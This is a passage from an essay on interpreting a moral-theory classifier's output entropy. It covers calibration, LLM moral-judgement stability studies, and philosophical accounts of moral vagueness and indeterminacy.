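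Sharpening can reverse which of two cases appears more ambiguous. An output of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats, more than the 0.69 of an even split between two theories. At $T=0.6$ its entropy falls to 0.48, while the even split stays at 0.69. Anyone claiming to show how much ethical pluralism a classifier has found therefore needs to justify the temperature. Aijaz and colleagues don't report fitting theirs to held-out labels or to annotators' shares.

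They do report figures that allow a rough check of calibration. The classifier's top-1 confidence was above 70% for only about 15% of cases. Even if it was 100% for all of those and exactly 70% for the rest, the average would be

$$0.15\times1+0.85\times0.70=0.745$$

The accuracy was 88.89%, so the classifier was underconfident by at least 14 percentage points. The expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so it was at least 0.14.

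This calculation assumes that both figures describe the same predictions, but the researchers don't specify whether they measured confidence before or after scaling. The entropies suggest that they measured it before. A distribution whose largest probability is at most 0.7 has an entropy of at least 0.61 nats, and it reaches that minimum only if one other subtheory has the remaining 0.3. If 85% of cases were still below 70% confidence after scaling, nearly all of them would have to be split between two subtheories, with almost no probability on the other thirteen. Otherwise, the average entropy would be higher than 0.61.

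If the confidence figures do come from before scaling, sharpening was the right correction for matching the labels, but 0.6 may still have been too much or too little. An entropy of 0.61 is compatible with a top probability of 0.7 and one strong rival, or with a top probability of about 0.9 and the rest spread evenly over fourteen subtheories. The researchers could settle whether 0.6 was right by publishing the accuracy for each confidence band after scaling.

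These figures also weaken the case for treating low confidence as a sign of moral ambiguity. Even if the classifier got all of its most confident cases right, it must have got about 87% of the others right. It would have done far worse if it had been choosing between equally good labels, so most of its low-confidence cases were fairly easy to label.

The training method may explain why. The final step uses XGBoost, which normally starts with equal scores for all classes and moves away from them in small steps. With few training cases and fifteen classes, it can learn to rank the right label first without giving it a high probability. Aijaz and colleagues attribute the imperfect accuracy to low confidence, but rescaling the confidence would not change the accuracy.

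### Other reasons for a wide spread

A moral disagreement is only one of several things that can produce a wide distribution, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | How developers could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | Stoic and Aristotelian ethics share the probability | The spread shrinks when they add up the subtheories in each family |
| Few training cases | The classifier has seen only a handful of hospital notes | The entropy falls as they add training cases |
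| Noisy labels | Two nearly identical notes have different labels | The entropy falls after experts relabel the training cases |
| Wording | A note is long or uses unusual vocabulary | A paraphrase with the same reasons gets a different entropy |
| Disagreement about the theory | Some readers see a duty and others a consequence | Independent annotators divide in the same way as the output |

Most of the pairs of theories that Aijaz and colleagues' classifier confused belonged to the same family. It most often confused Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic virtue ethics with each other, and act utilitarianism with preference utilitarianism. A case that got 0.3 for each of the three virtue theories and 0.1 for act utilitarianism would have an entropy of 1.31 nats over subtheories but only 0.33 over families. Confucian and Stoic writers might well agree about what the nurse should do, so the classifier's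 confusion between their theories doesn't make her decision a dilemma.

The classifier never confused divine command theory or Ross's prima facie duties with anything else. Ross's theory is about weighing conflicting duties, so its cases should include some of the hardest moral decisions in the benchmark, yet they were among the easiest to label. A text about "competing obligations" can make the theory obvious while leaving the reader very unsure what to do.

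Evidence from other text classifiers suggests that a model's uncertainty only partly matches human disagreement. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared the two on ChaosNLI, whose texts come from different sources. The average entropy of a group of small models had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the entropy of the human labels for texts from one source, but −0.01 for texts from another. For a group of larger models, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.13. A developer who finds a decent correlation on Reddit posts therefore can't assume that it will hold for hospital notes.

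The closest comparison to theory labels comes from Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*. Their models identified human values in arguments, and moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and purity, in tweets and Reddit posts. Correlations between model and human entropy were higher for models that had learned from the annotators' shares:

| Training labels for RoBERTa | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
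|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Annotators' shares | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Most texts had only three to five annotations, which makes the human entropy a rough estimate and probably lowers all these correlations. The correlations still leave plenty of room for other causes, and Falk and Lapesa found one in the wording. For the arguments, features such as length, emotional tone and irony accounted for about 3% of the variation in human disagreement but between 5% and 16% of the variation in the models' uncertainty. People disagreed more about longer texts, but the models trained on majority votes were less uncertain about them. A theory classifier with the same tendency would be most confident about the long, complicated notes that readers disagree about.

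Training on shares also often left the models uncertain about Reddit posts that the annotators agreed on, so many of their wide distributions were false alarms.

Annotators also disagree more about some categories than others, whatever the text. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), they agreed less about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness. Modelling each annotator separately improved the classifier by 11 to 20 percentage points for the first three categories and by 7 to 10 for the other two. If the same pattern holds for theory labels, notes that appeal to God's commands might divide annotators more than notes that appeal to suffering, simply because some annotators know religious arguments better than others. Developers should therefore compare a case's entropy with that of other cases that have the same leading theory.

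### Confident answers where people disagree

A narrow spread can also mislead. Russo and colleagues collected Reddit dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgements each. For every dilemma, they asked a model for as many verdicts as there were human ones, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that approved of the behaviour. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. It was slightly smaller, at 0.22, for a panel that mixed the answers of several models.

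The gap grew as people became more divided, even for the panel, which missed by about 0.3 on the most contested dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Such uniform answers would widen the gap for any model, since one that always gives the majority's verdict misses by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by 0.45 when 55% do.

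Chance accounts for a small part of the result. Even if people and a model are both evenly divided, two samples of 32 verdicts will differ by about 0.10 on average. The rest is the models' failure to reproduce human disagreement. The gap between the models' narrow range of values and people's wider one was also largest on contested dilemmas.

These results show that a language model can give consistent answers when asked repeatedly about cases that divide people. Developers who use such a model to label theories therefore can't treat its consistency as evidence that human annotators would agree. The results cover only verdicts, so they don't show how well a model would predict a split over theories.

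### Edits that should change nothing

Another way to study the spread is to edit a case without changing its moral content and see whether the output changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a language model to rewrite 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Other edits retold the story in a neutral first-person or third-person voice. Four models then judged who was at fault in each version.

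Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repetition alone would, since 8.3% changed when the models judged the unedited text again. The models differed, however. GPT-4.1's verdicts changed only 3.9% of the time on repetition but 7.3% of the time after surface edits, so the edits probably had some effect on that model. DeepSeek V3's verdicts changed 13.4% of the time on repetition, more often than after surface edits. Aijaz and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to score the theories. Scoring theories is a different task from assigning blame, but those scores may be similarly unstable.

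Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts. Some of that effect may be due to the instructions, which the researchers also adapted to each format. In a separate test on unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Free-form advice, which another model sorted into verdicts, differed from the original verdicts in 55% of cases.

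Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also measured how much each model's verdicts varied when they asked it about the same dilemma fifteen times. They expressed this variation as entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dilemmas with higher entropy were more likely to flip after an edit: the predicted flip rate was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. High entropy is therefore a useful warning that a small change could alter the answer. The researchers take the unstable cases to be morally ambiguous. This is plausible, but a badly written story about an obvious wrong could also produce unstable verdicts, and they didn't compare the models' entropy with the spread of human judgements.

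Instability also occurs in clear-cut cases. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, emotionally charged passages or pictures before moral scenarios, drawing on a set of 60 that included a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work and a foul smell. When both available actions broke some moral rule, the text passages shifted a model's probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When one action was clearly right, unpleasant passages lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing it by almost 30 points.

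Much of that drop came from adding any passage at all. Compared with a neutral passage, the unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points. Three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested with text had only three or four billion parameters, so the effect sizes may not hold for larger models. The neutral passages are the most useful part of the design for someone testing a theory classifier, because without them a researcher could mistake a reaction to extra text for a reaction to its emotional content.

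A classifier that gave the same output for every text would pass every test of this kind, so developers also need edits that should change the output. Morlat, Chartouny and colleagues (2025) provide a template in *Morality Is Contextual*. They took six actions, such as euthanasia and lying out of self-interest, and wrote 50 versions of each with different circumstances. They asked 101 people to respond with blame, support or neither. Judgements of the same action fell into distinct groups depending on the circumstances. A system that predicts people's judgements should reproduce those differences. For a theory classifier, the equivalent edit would be to replace the reason the writer gives for a judgement.

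### A test of what the spread measures

To find out whether high entropy marks a moral difficulty, researchers need cases that separate disagreement about which theory a text relies on from disagreement about whether the act was right. People can disagree about either or both.

| | People agree about the act | People disagree about the act |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree about the theory** | A nurse returns a purse "because I promised to look after it" | A nurse withholds a diagnosis "because the news would have caused a panic" |
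| **People disagree about the theory** | A nurse washes her hands "because the rule protects patients" | A nurse withholds a diagnosis "because the consultant told me to wait and she was frightened" |

If the classifier's entropy is high for the bottom row and low for the top row, it measures how hard it is to name the theory. To count as a sign of moral difficulty, it would also have to be higher in the right-hand column than in the left. Training a classifier only on theory labels gives us no obvious reason to expect that pattern. The classifier could easily give the handwashing note a wider spread than the first diagnosis note, although hardly anyone objects to handwashing.

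The test would use 200 cases, 50 of each of the four types, with lengths and settings similar across types. One group of annotators should choose the cases and a second should label them for the test. If one group did both, some cases would look evenly divided only because of who happened to label them first. The second group should mark every theory the writer relies on, name the main one, and judge separately whether the nurse acted rightly. With 40 people per case, the standard error of an even split is about 8 percentage points, and the test needs 8,000 completed forms.

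Researchers can split the 40 annotators into two groups of 20 and see how well the entropy of one group's choices predicts the entropy of the other's. This gives a realistic standard for the classifier, whose entropy they can compare with the same choices. They should first fit the temperature on separate cases, using the main theory named by one random annotator for each case. They should also report the distribution error next to that of a simple baseline, such as predicting the average human split for every case.

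Each case then needs several edited versions. Irrelevant edits could rename the ward, retell the note in the third person or add a neutral opening sentence, while a relevant edit would replace the reason given in the note. Annotators should label a sample of both kinds to confirm that only relevant edits change their answers. Researchers can then measure how far each edit moves the classifier's output, using the same distance measure as for the distribution error, and compare this with the movement between two training runs on the unedited text. If the output moves by 0.03 between training runs, 0.04 after irrelevant edits and 0.40 after a change of reason, its spread depends mostly on the reason. If renaming the ward moves it by 0.20, the entropy of the output for a single note is too unstable to show that the note is ambiguous.

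## Telling the model's uncertainty from moral indeterminacy

A classifier's output may stay spread out even after developers have improved its training and confirmed that irrelevant edits don't change it. The question may then have an answer that the model can't identify, or it may have no answer. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams, 2017) illustrates the difference with two versions of a story. You may have promised to vote for Mary for party president, but you now learn that Fred's policies are much better. In one version, you can't remember whether you promised. In the other, you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous, and you had been drinking and were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. You know all the underlying facts, and they don't settle whether you promised.

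Suppose you ought to vote for Mary only if you promised to at a party. If you have forgotten what you said, a recording of the party would help. But if you remember your words and they were a borderline case of promising, the recording wouldn't help, and it is also unsettled whether you ought to vote for her. This is moral indeterminacy, in which no fact settles a moral question, even for someone who knows everything else relevant.

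The nurse's case can vary in the same way. Suppose the patient asks about her results, the nurse answers "I'll see what I can tell you", and the nurse later tells her nothing. A program that predicts whether the nurse broke a promise could return 0.5 for either of two reasons. If the nurse's note records only that they talked, the program lacks a fact it needs. If the note quotes her answer exactly, the program may have every fact, and there may still be no definite answer.

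It can also be indeterminate which theory the note relies on, because "consequentialist" has borderline cases, as "promise" does. But a clear theory label is no evidence that the moral question has an answer, since a nurse may appeal only to duty when defending a borderline act.

### Where moral questions run out of answers

Many moral terms have no precise boundary. *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* (Gamester, 2025) borrows an example from Miriam Schoenfield. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and nobody can find the exact second at which looking away becomes wrong. *Moral Vagueness* (Constantinescu) gives a similar example. It is wrong to take 5,000 millilitres of blood from someone for a test, and taking one millilitre less seems to make no moral difference. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion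 that taking a single millilitre is wrong. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, and they generally treat it as the mark of a vague term.

Whether a term has borderline cases can depend on the moral theory. Constantinescu uses honesty as another example, since one more white lie doesn't seem to turn an honest person into a dishonest one. But he notes that a strict Kantian might draw the line at the first lie.

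Promises can also introduce vagueness, even if the moral rules are precise. Someone who promises not to work at the weekend makes the boundaries of "work" and "weekend" morally important. A nurse who promises to return "soon" does the same for "soon".

Some terms depend on a cluster of criteria. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty imagines that a morally responsible person is typically rational, self-governing and able to act on ethical reasons. Someone with only some of these capacities may be a borderline case, although there is no single scale to place them on. A patient who understands her diagnosis but can't weigh her options might be a borderline case of competence for the same reason.

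Other questions lack an answer because two values have no fixed rate of exchange. Williams imagines choosing which of two charity shops to give a bag of goods to, one supporting homeless people and the other the arts. You might know exactly what the money would do in each place, but there may still be no fact about how much extra art for poor children would justify somebody sleeping rough for one more night. The nurse has a similar problem if she has to weigh the patient's peace of mind against the patient's chance to plan.

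Williams uses "indeterminacy" for all these cases. Peterson (2023), in *Moral Indeterminacy and Vagueness*, reserves "vagueness" for terms that generate a sorites series and "indeterminacy" for the remaining cases, because the two sometimes lead to different verdicts about what to do.

Some philosophers doubt that moral questions ever lack answers. Ronald Dworkin argued that every legal question has a determinate answer, and later extended this view to ethics. Anyone who agrees must explain away the sorites series. They could say that our familiar rules only approximate a perfectly precise moral code. Williams finds such a code hard to imagine. Even a utilitarian who counts only pleasure would need every outcome to contain an exact amount of it.

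### Three accounts of a borderline case

According to semantic accounts, people have never settled how to apply certain words. Dougherty's example is Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in playing with string. The facts about Cornelius are precise, but our use of "kitten" doesn't settle whether the word applies to him. There are several acceptable ways to make the word precise, which philosophers call sharpenings, and Cornelius counts as a kitten on only some of them.

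Moral questions seem less likely to depend on word use in this way. Suppose someone is agonising over whether a borderline act is wrong, and a linguistic anthropologist tells her that her community's conventions apply "wrong" to it. Dougherty doubts that this should settle the question for her. The semantic account also makes it hard to explain how two communities with different conventions could disagree about what is wrong, since they might only be using the word differently. A large dataset of moral labels resembles the anthropologist's report, since it records how a group of people applies moral words.

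Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On this view, there is an exact instant at which Darryl's inattention becomes wrong. Dougherty finds an early version in Samuel Clarke's lectures of 1704–5. Clarke compared right and wrong to two colours that blend so gradually that even a skilled eye can't find the boundary, although the colours are entirely different. In the best-known modern version, Timothy Williamson argues that a word's boundary depends on how the whole community uses it and would shift if that use changed slightly. Even a correct guess about the boundary could therefore easily have been false, so it doesn't count as knowledge.

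Williams thinks this explanation fails for moral words, because their reference doesn't shift so easily. He relies on a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. On a planet otherwise like ours, people apply "permissible" according to Kant's categorical imperative, while people on Earth apply it according to a consequentialist standard. Visitors from Earth would conclude that the inhabitants disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that the word had a different meaning there. If even this large difference in use leaves the reference unchanged, small differences should too.

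Epistemicists also have to accept that a microscopic change can make an act wrong. Dougherty considers an embryo developing in an incubator. At some stage it would become wrong to end its life to save a cat, and on the epistemic account this could depend on a microscopic difference. Critics add that a duty nobody can know about can't guide anyone's actions.

On metaphysical accounts, the indeterminacy is in the world itself, so even an omniscient being with a perfectly precise language would find no answer. Philosophers long dismissed this idea as incoherent, but it now has serious defenders. Dougherty sees no special problem in applying it to ethics, but Constantinescu does, at least for those who believe moral properties are real and can't be reduced to natural ones. On one account, a vague property covers a range of precise properties, as "blue" covers many exact shades. Impermissibility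 would then cover various precise acts of promise-breaking, harm and deceit, and would look more like a loose list than a distinctive moral property. Williams thinks treating indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world avoids this objection.

### Whether there is a fact behind the 0.5

The choice between these accounts affects whether a probability is the right way to describe a borderline case. Suppose everyone knows exactly what the nurse said, and a system still gives a probability of 0.5 that she made a promise. If epistemicists are right, there is a hidden fact about whether she did, and the number can represent our ignorance of it. If they are wrong, there may be no such fact, and the 0.5 would misleadingly imply that there is one to discover.

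The best argument for using a probability is that it needs no new theory. People already have ways to reason and act under uncertainty, and it doesn't seem to matter whether the uncertainty comes from a bad memory, an unreliable witness or a boundary whose location is unknown.

The best argument against treating moral indeterminacy as a kind of uncertainty is that the two call for different attitudes. Someone who is unsure whether she made a promise can wonder about it, look for evidence and hope for a particular answer. None of this makes sense if she knows that nothing settles the question. A hospital that sees a model output of 0.5 may order a review or pay for more labels, but neither will help if the relevant facts are already known and don't settle the question.

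However, rejecting epistemicism doesn't rule out using probabilities. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron hold that some facts about the future are genuinely unsettled, but that ordinary uncertainty about them is still appropriate. For example, someone might assign a probability of 0.3 to flooding stopping tomorrow's trains. Williams considers this the most promising way to treat moral indeterminacy as a kind of uncertainty. The analogy is imperfect because the question of whether the nurse promised may never be settled, whereas the question about the trains will be settled tomorrow.

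Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. On their view, 0.5 could mean that "she promised" is half true, and a person who knows this should be 0.5 confident that she promised. There is no hidden fact, so further inquiry shouldn't change the number.

Some theories of truth are incompatible with a probability distribution. Williams argues that if borderline statements are neither true nor false, a person who knows this should have no confidence in either "she promised" or "she didn't promise". If borderline statements are both true and false, the person should be fully confident in both. The two confidence levels add up to zero in the first case and two in the second, but a probability distribution requires them to add up to one.

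Williams shows that the treatment of a borderline case can also change a decision. Suppose a moral rule gives an outcome a value of 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. One act leads to an outcome that is borderline for that feature, and the alternative is worth 0.8. If the vagueness counts as uncertainty about facts and we think both possibilities equally likely, the act is worth

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$$

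and the alternative is better. If it counts as uncertainty about values, Williams thinks it should be left out of the calculation. The act is then worth either 1 or 0, and we can't know whether it beats 0.8. Both treatments assume that there is a hidden fact. Williams leans towards treating the uncertainty as factual but knows of no compelling argument for either view.

His discussion of other theories suggests further answers. Suppose the rule bases an outcome's value on whether it is true that the outcome has the feature.

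| View of the borderline outcome | Its value | Compared with 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact, with a credence of 0.5 | 0.5 | Worse |
| Hidden value, left out of the calculation | 1 or 0 | Nobody can know |
| Neither true nor false that it has the feature | 0 | Worse |
| Both true and false | 1 | Better |
| True to degree 0.5 | 0.5 | Worse |
| True to degree 0.9 | 0.9 | Better |
| True on some sharpenings only | 1 on some, 0 on others | Indeterminate |

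A classifier's output can't show which row applies. Even if epistemicists are right that there is a hidden boundary, a classifier trained on human labels estimates how people label cases, and those labels may not match the boundary. Nobody could test the classifier's calibration against the boundary either, because nobody can find out which side a borderline case falls on.

### Hard comparisons and small improvements

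There is a separate debate about values that have no fixed exchange rate. Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. The journey could be anything from nearly hopeless to easy. Staying is definitely better if the journey is nearly hopeless, and leaving is definitely better if it is easy. In between, neither option is definitely better.

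A small improvement can test whether the options in the middle are equally good. If they were, making the journey slightly safer would make leaving better. The student would probably still be torn, which suggests that the options were not equal. But the test can't show that the comparison is indeterminate, because the student would also still be torn if one option were much better but nobody could tell which.

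Williams uses a small improvement to question one way of representing such choices with probabilities, as exact ties in expected value. If you may give to either charity because their expected values are tied, an extra penny for one should break the tie, but the choice seems just as hard with the penny. The objection applies only if expected value decides which choices are permissible. You can still be uncertain which charity is better after adding the penny.

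Broome believes that these hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. One option is definitely better only if it is better on every sharpening of "better", and in the middle range it is better on some sharpenings but not others. The alternative he considers is "hard" incommensurateness, where it is definite that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. One argument for vagueness is that the middle range seems graded. As the journey becomes safer, leaving is better on more of the sharpenings. Under hard incommensurateness, vagueness couldn't explain this gradation, but something else might, so Broome regards the argument as inconclusive.

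Broome previously relied more on a "collapsing principle". If it's definitely false that staying is better than leaving, but not definitely false that leaving is better than staying, the principle implies that leaving is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample in which he prefers any large country to any that isn't large for a holiday, and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland definitely isn't large, and France is borderline. It's therefore definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would require France to be definitely large. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of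 hard comparisons even without the principle.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang rejects this explanation. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the question by arbitrarily stipulating that he is. Zeller (2025) quotes an earlier paper in which Chang allowed that a coin flip could settle such a question. But suppose you are choosing between careers in investment banking and interior design, and you stipulate that banking is better. According to Chang, how the careers compare is still an open question. The importance of the choice isn't the only reason, since a teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's hasn't settled which is more beautiful either.

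Chang's own explanation is that such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She thinks vagueness in moral terms is more plausible when we have to draw a line through a series of similar items, such as lives that are slightly more or less good.

Chang's argument depends on the claim that stipulation settles ordinary vagueness, which is doubtful for moral terms. Constantinescu observes that the law may ban something for people under 18, but nobody thinks it stops being harmful to them the moment they turn 18. "Harmful" is vague, yet the legal cutoff doesn't settle the moral question. Chang replies that if stipulation can't settle moral vagueness, calling a hard comparison vague no longer explains much. That is a fair challenge, but Constantinescu's example still shows that we can't rule out vagueness just because a question stays open after a stipulation.

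The disagreement affects which labels a classifier needs. Suppose it predicts whether telling the patient is better than, worse than or equal to keeping quiet. If Broome is right, each precise standard gives one of these labels, and a spread of probabilities could at least partly reflect the conflict between standards. If Chang is right and the options are on a par, all three labels are wrong and the classifier would need a fourth.

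### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as the result of a fair coin toss, and remains however much data the model is trained on.

One way to estimate the two is to train $M$ versions of a model and compare their outputs $p_m$ with the average output $\bar p$:

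$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)+\frac1M\sum_m D(p_m\|\bar p)$$

The left-hand side is the entropy of the average output $\bar p$. The average entropy of the separate outputs represents aleatoric uncertainty, and their average divergence from $\bar p$ represents epistemic uncertainty. If two models both return 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.693 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one returns 0.9 and 0.1 and the other returns 0.1 and 0.9, the total is the same, but 0.325 nats are aleatoric and 0.368 are epistemic.

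Moral indeterminacy doesn't fit this division well. It resembles aleatoric uncertainty in that more data can't remove it, but a tossed coin lands on one side, whereas a borderline promise may never turn out to be a promise or not. The randomness comes from which annotator labels the case. If annotators split evenly on whether the nurse's words were a promise, a well-trained model will return 0.5 whether they disagree about a borderline case or half of them have misunderstood the note.

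The terminology is also confusing because epistemicists about vagueness describe ignorance that can't be reduced. More examples of Darryl looking away would never reveal the instant at which it becomes wrong. In machine-learning terms this uncertainty would count as aleatoric, although epistemicists think it is pure ignorance. The division therefore groups cases where a moral boundary exists but is hidden with cases where there is no moral fact.

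Critics have recently questioned whether the division is stable even for ordinary predictions. Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the information the model receives. If the notes never mention whether the patient asked for her results, differences caused by that fact look like noise. Once the hospital adds it to the notes, the model can learn from it, and some of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty disappears.

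Another criticism is that developers estimate both kinds of uncertainty with the same imperfect models. For example, if ten versions of an XGBoost classifier stop training too early, they could all return nearly even distributions. The formula would count this uncertainty as aleatoric because the versions agree, even though more training would reduce it. Developers therefore can't take a high aleatoric figure as evidence that a moral question has no answer.

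### Data, facts and reflection as evidence

Developers can still look for signs of whether the uncertainty comes from the model or from moral indeterminacy by changing the information available to the model or its judges. The simplest check is to add training data. If entropy then falls, that suggests the model lacked examples.

The model could also become more confident for a reason unrelated to morality. Suppose the labelling instructions require annotators to count "I'll see what I can tell you" as a promise. The model will learn to apply that label with high confidence, even though the instructions only stipulated the answer. If the annotators instead split evenly, more labels will make the estimate of 0.5 more precise without showing why they disagree.

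A better way to tell whether a fact is missing is to ask if more information about the case would settle the moral question. Gamester imagines that Batman knows it is wrong for the Joker to press a button if it is connected to explosives, but can't find out whether it is connected. Learning about the wiring would settle the question. But in a borderline case, people could know every descriptive fact and still have no good reason to choose either answer.

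Developers could give annotators a fuller account of the nurse's conversation and see whether they agree. If they still disagree, an important fact may be missing. The extra details may also produce agreement by replacing a borderline case with a clear one. For example, learning that the patient had asked not to hear her results might settle that version of the case, but not one in which she never expressed a wish.

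Reflection by informed judges comes closest to a test of indeterminacy. Gamester is developing an account for philosophers who think moral judgements express practical attitudes. On this account, a verdict is stable if it would survive every further improvement to a person's moral outlook, by that person's own standards. A moral claim is determinately true if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could reach. If no verdict is stable, or reasonable people could reach conflicting stable verdicts, the matter is indeterminate.

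Real annotators can only approximate this. Researchers could ask philosophers and nurses to judge a case, read each other's reasons and judge it again a week later. If their views converge, the first split was probably due to haste or missed arguments, though one persuasive expert may also have swayed the others. If they remain divided, some may have made a mistake that further discussion would expose. The choice of judges matters too, since Gamester leaves open which outlooks count as reasonable.

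Epistemicists can also accept a lasting split and still hold that there is a hidden fact about where the boundary lies, because they expect people to remain ignorant of it however long they reflect. Both sides therefore predict persistent uncertainty, so no experiment with annotators can decide between them.

The form should at least let judges agree that a case is borderline. Dougherty points out that people who meet Cornelius will soon agree that he is a borderline case of a kitten. If the only choices are "kitten" and "not a kitten", this agreement will look like disagreement. Developers should offer separate answers for "I don't know" and "I know enough, but nothing settles it". If informed judges consistently choose the second answer even after reading opposing arguments, that is fairly good evidence of indeterminacy.

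### Keeping the difference in the output

Suppose a patient asks for her results and the nurse waits for the family to arrive. Everyone agrees that waiting up to four hours is permissible and that waiting more than ten isn't. Any cut-off between four and ten hours is an acceptable sharpening of "permissible delay".

If records show that the wait was either 1 hour or 24 hours, with equal probability, the question has a determinate answer, but we don't know which because we don't know how long the wait was. If we know the wait was exactly 7 hours, the question still has no determinate answer. If records show that it was either 1 hour or 7 hours, we don't know the length, and the question has a determinate answer only if the wait was 1 hour.

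| Wait | Single probability of "permissible" | Permissible, indeterminate, wrong | Set of probabilities of "permissible" | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 24 hours | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 on every cut-off | Determinate, but we don't know the answer |
| 7 hours | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 on some, 1 on others | Indeterminate |
| 1 or 7 hours | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 on some, 1 on others | Permissible if 1 hour, indeterminate if 7 |

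The single probability for a 7-hour wait gives equal weight to every cut-off between 4 and 10 hours. With that weighting, it equals the probability for a wait that was either 1 or 24 hours, although finding the missing record would settle only the second case. The other representations distinguish the two cases.

An explicit "indeterminate" label is the easiest to collect and report. It differs from marking several theories on a response set, which shows that they all apply. Its main drawback is that it hides differences between borderline cases. A wait of five hours is closer to clearly permissible than one of nine hours, but both get the same label. Annotators may also use it to avoid difficult decisions. The label also needs boundaries, and any precise ones will be somewhat arbitrary. In the *Moral Compass* scoring system, for example, a score of −0.39 is grey while one of −0.41 is wrong.

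A set of distributions keeps different standards separate instead of averaging them, which is also useful for theory labels. Suppose a nurse writes that she followed the consultant's instruction because wards are safer when nurses do. If the main theory depends on her immediate reason, the distribution over consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics might be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If it depends on her deeper reason, the distribution might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, doesn't show that the label is fairly clear under each standard.

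To build such a set, developers would need separate labels for each standard, which could double the cost of annotation. Training several models with different random starting points isn't a substitute, because their disagreements reflect accidents of training. The report must also explain what the set contains. As Williams notes, philosophers also use sets of probabilities to represent ordinary uncertainty, so readers could otherwise mistake a range from 0.2 to 0.7 for a sign of weak evidence. Wide ranges can also be unhelpful, as with the 7-hour wait, where the set contains both 0 and 1.

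Supervaluation counts a claim as determinately true if it holds on every acceptable sharpening in the set, determinately false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate. In the nurse's note about the consultant, it is indeterminate which theory has the highest probability, but it is determinate that virtue ethics doesn't. Supervaluation also preserves connections between cases. Every cut-off that permits an 8-hour wait permits a 7-hour one, so the longer wait can't be permissible while the shorter one is wrong. Giving each wait a separate 0.5 probability of being permissible would not convey this connection.

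These connections matter when someone makes several choices. In Chang's example, a person choosing between banking with a bonus and interior design arbitrarily judges interior design better and chooses it. The person then judges banking without the bonus better than interior design and switches, ending up with a worse job than the banking job they first turned down. On every sharpening, banking with the bonus is better than banking without it, so no single sharpening supports both judgements. A system that settles each comparison separately could make this mistake.

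The cost of supervaluation is that a single unusual standard can make a claim indeterminate. If 99 sharpenings permit a wait and one forbids it, the result is the same as for an even split. Counting the share of sharpenings on which the claim is true would preserve the difference, and Gamester suggests this as a way to define degrees of truth. But the share depends on how we count them. If the cut-offs are spread evenly in hours, a 7-hour wait is permissible on half of them. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios of time as equal steps, the share is

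$$\frac{\ln(10/7)}{\ln(10/4)}\approx0.39$$

There is no obvious moral reason to prefer one scale to the other.

Both the set and the supervaluation rule also draw a sharp boundary around the borderline cases. If the limits are four and ten hours, a wait of 3 hours and 59 minutes is determinately permissible, but a wait two minutes longer isn't. Yet it seems as hard to say exactly where the borderline cases begin as where permissible waits end. Allowing several possible limits for the set only adds another boundary around those limits. Developers can't remove this problem, but they can measure its effect by moving the limits, for example by half an hour, and reporting which cases change category.

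## Getting from theories to a verdict

A classifier could return 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the nurse's case whether or not the three theories disagree about what she should do. Suppose the patient asks for her diagnosis because she wants to make a will. A consequentialist would tell her so that she can plan, a deontologist because she has a right to know, and a virtue ethicist because an honest and kind nurse would. A note that gives all three reasons may get this high-entropy distribution even though the nurse faces no dilemma.

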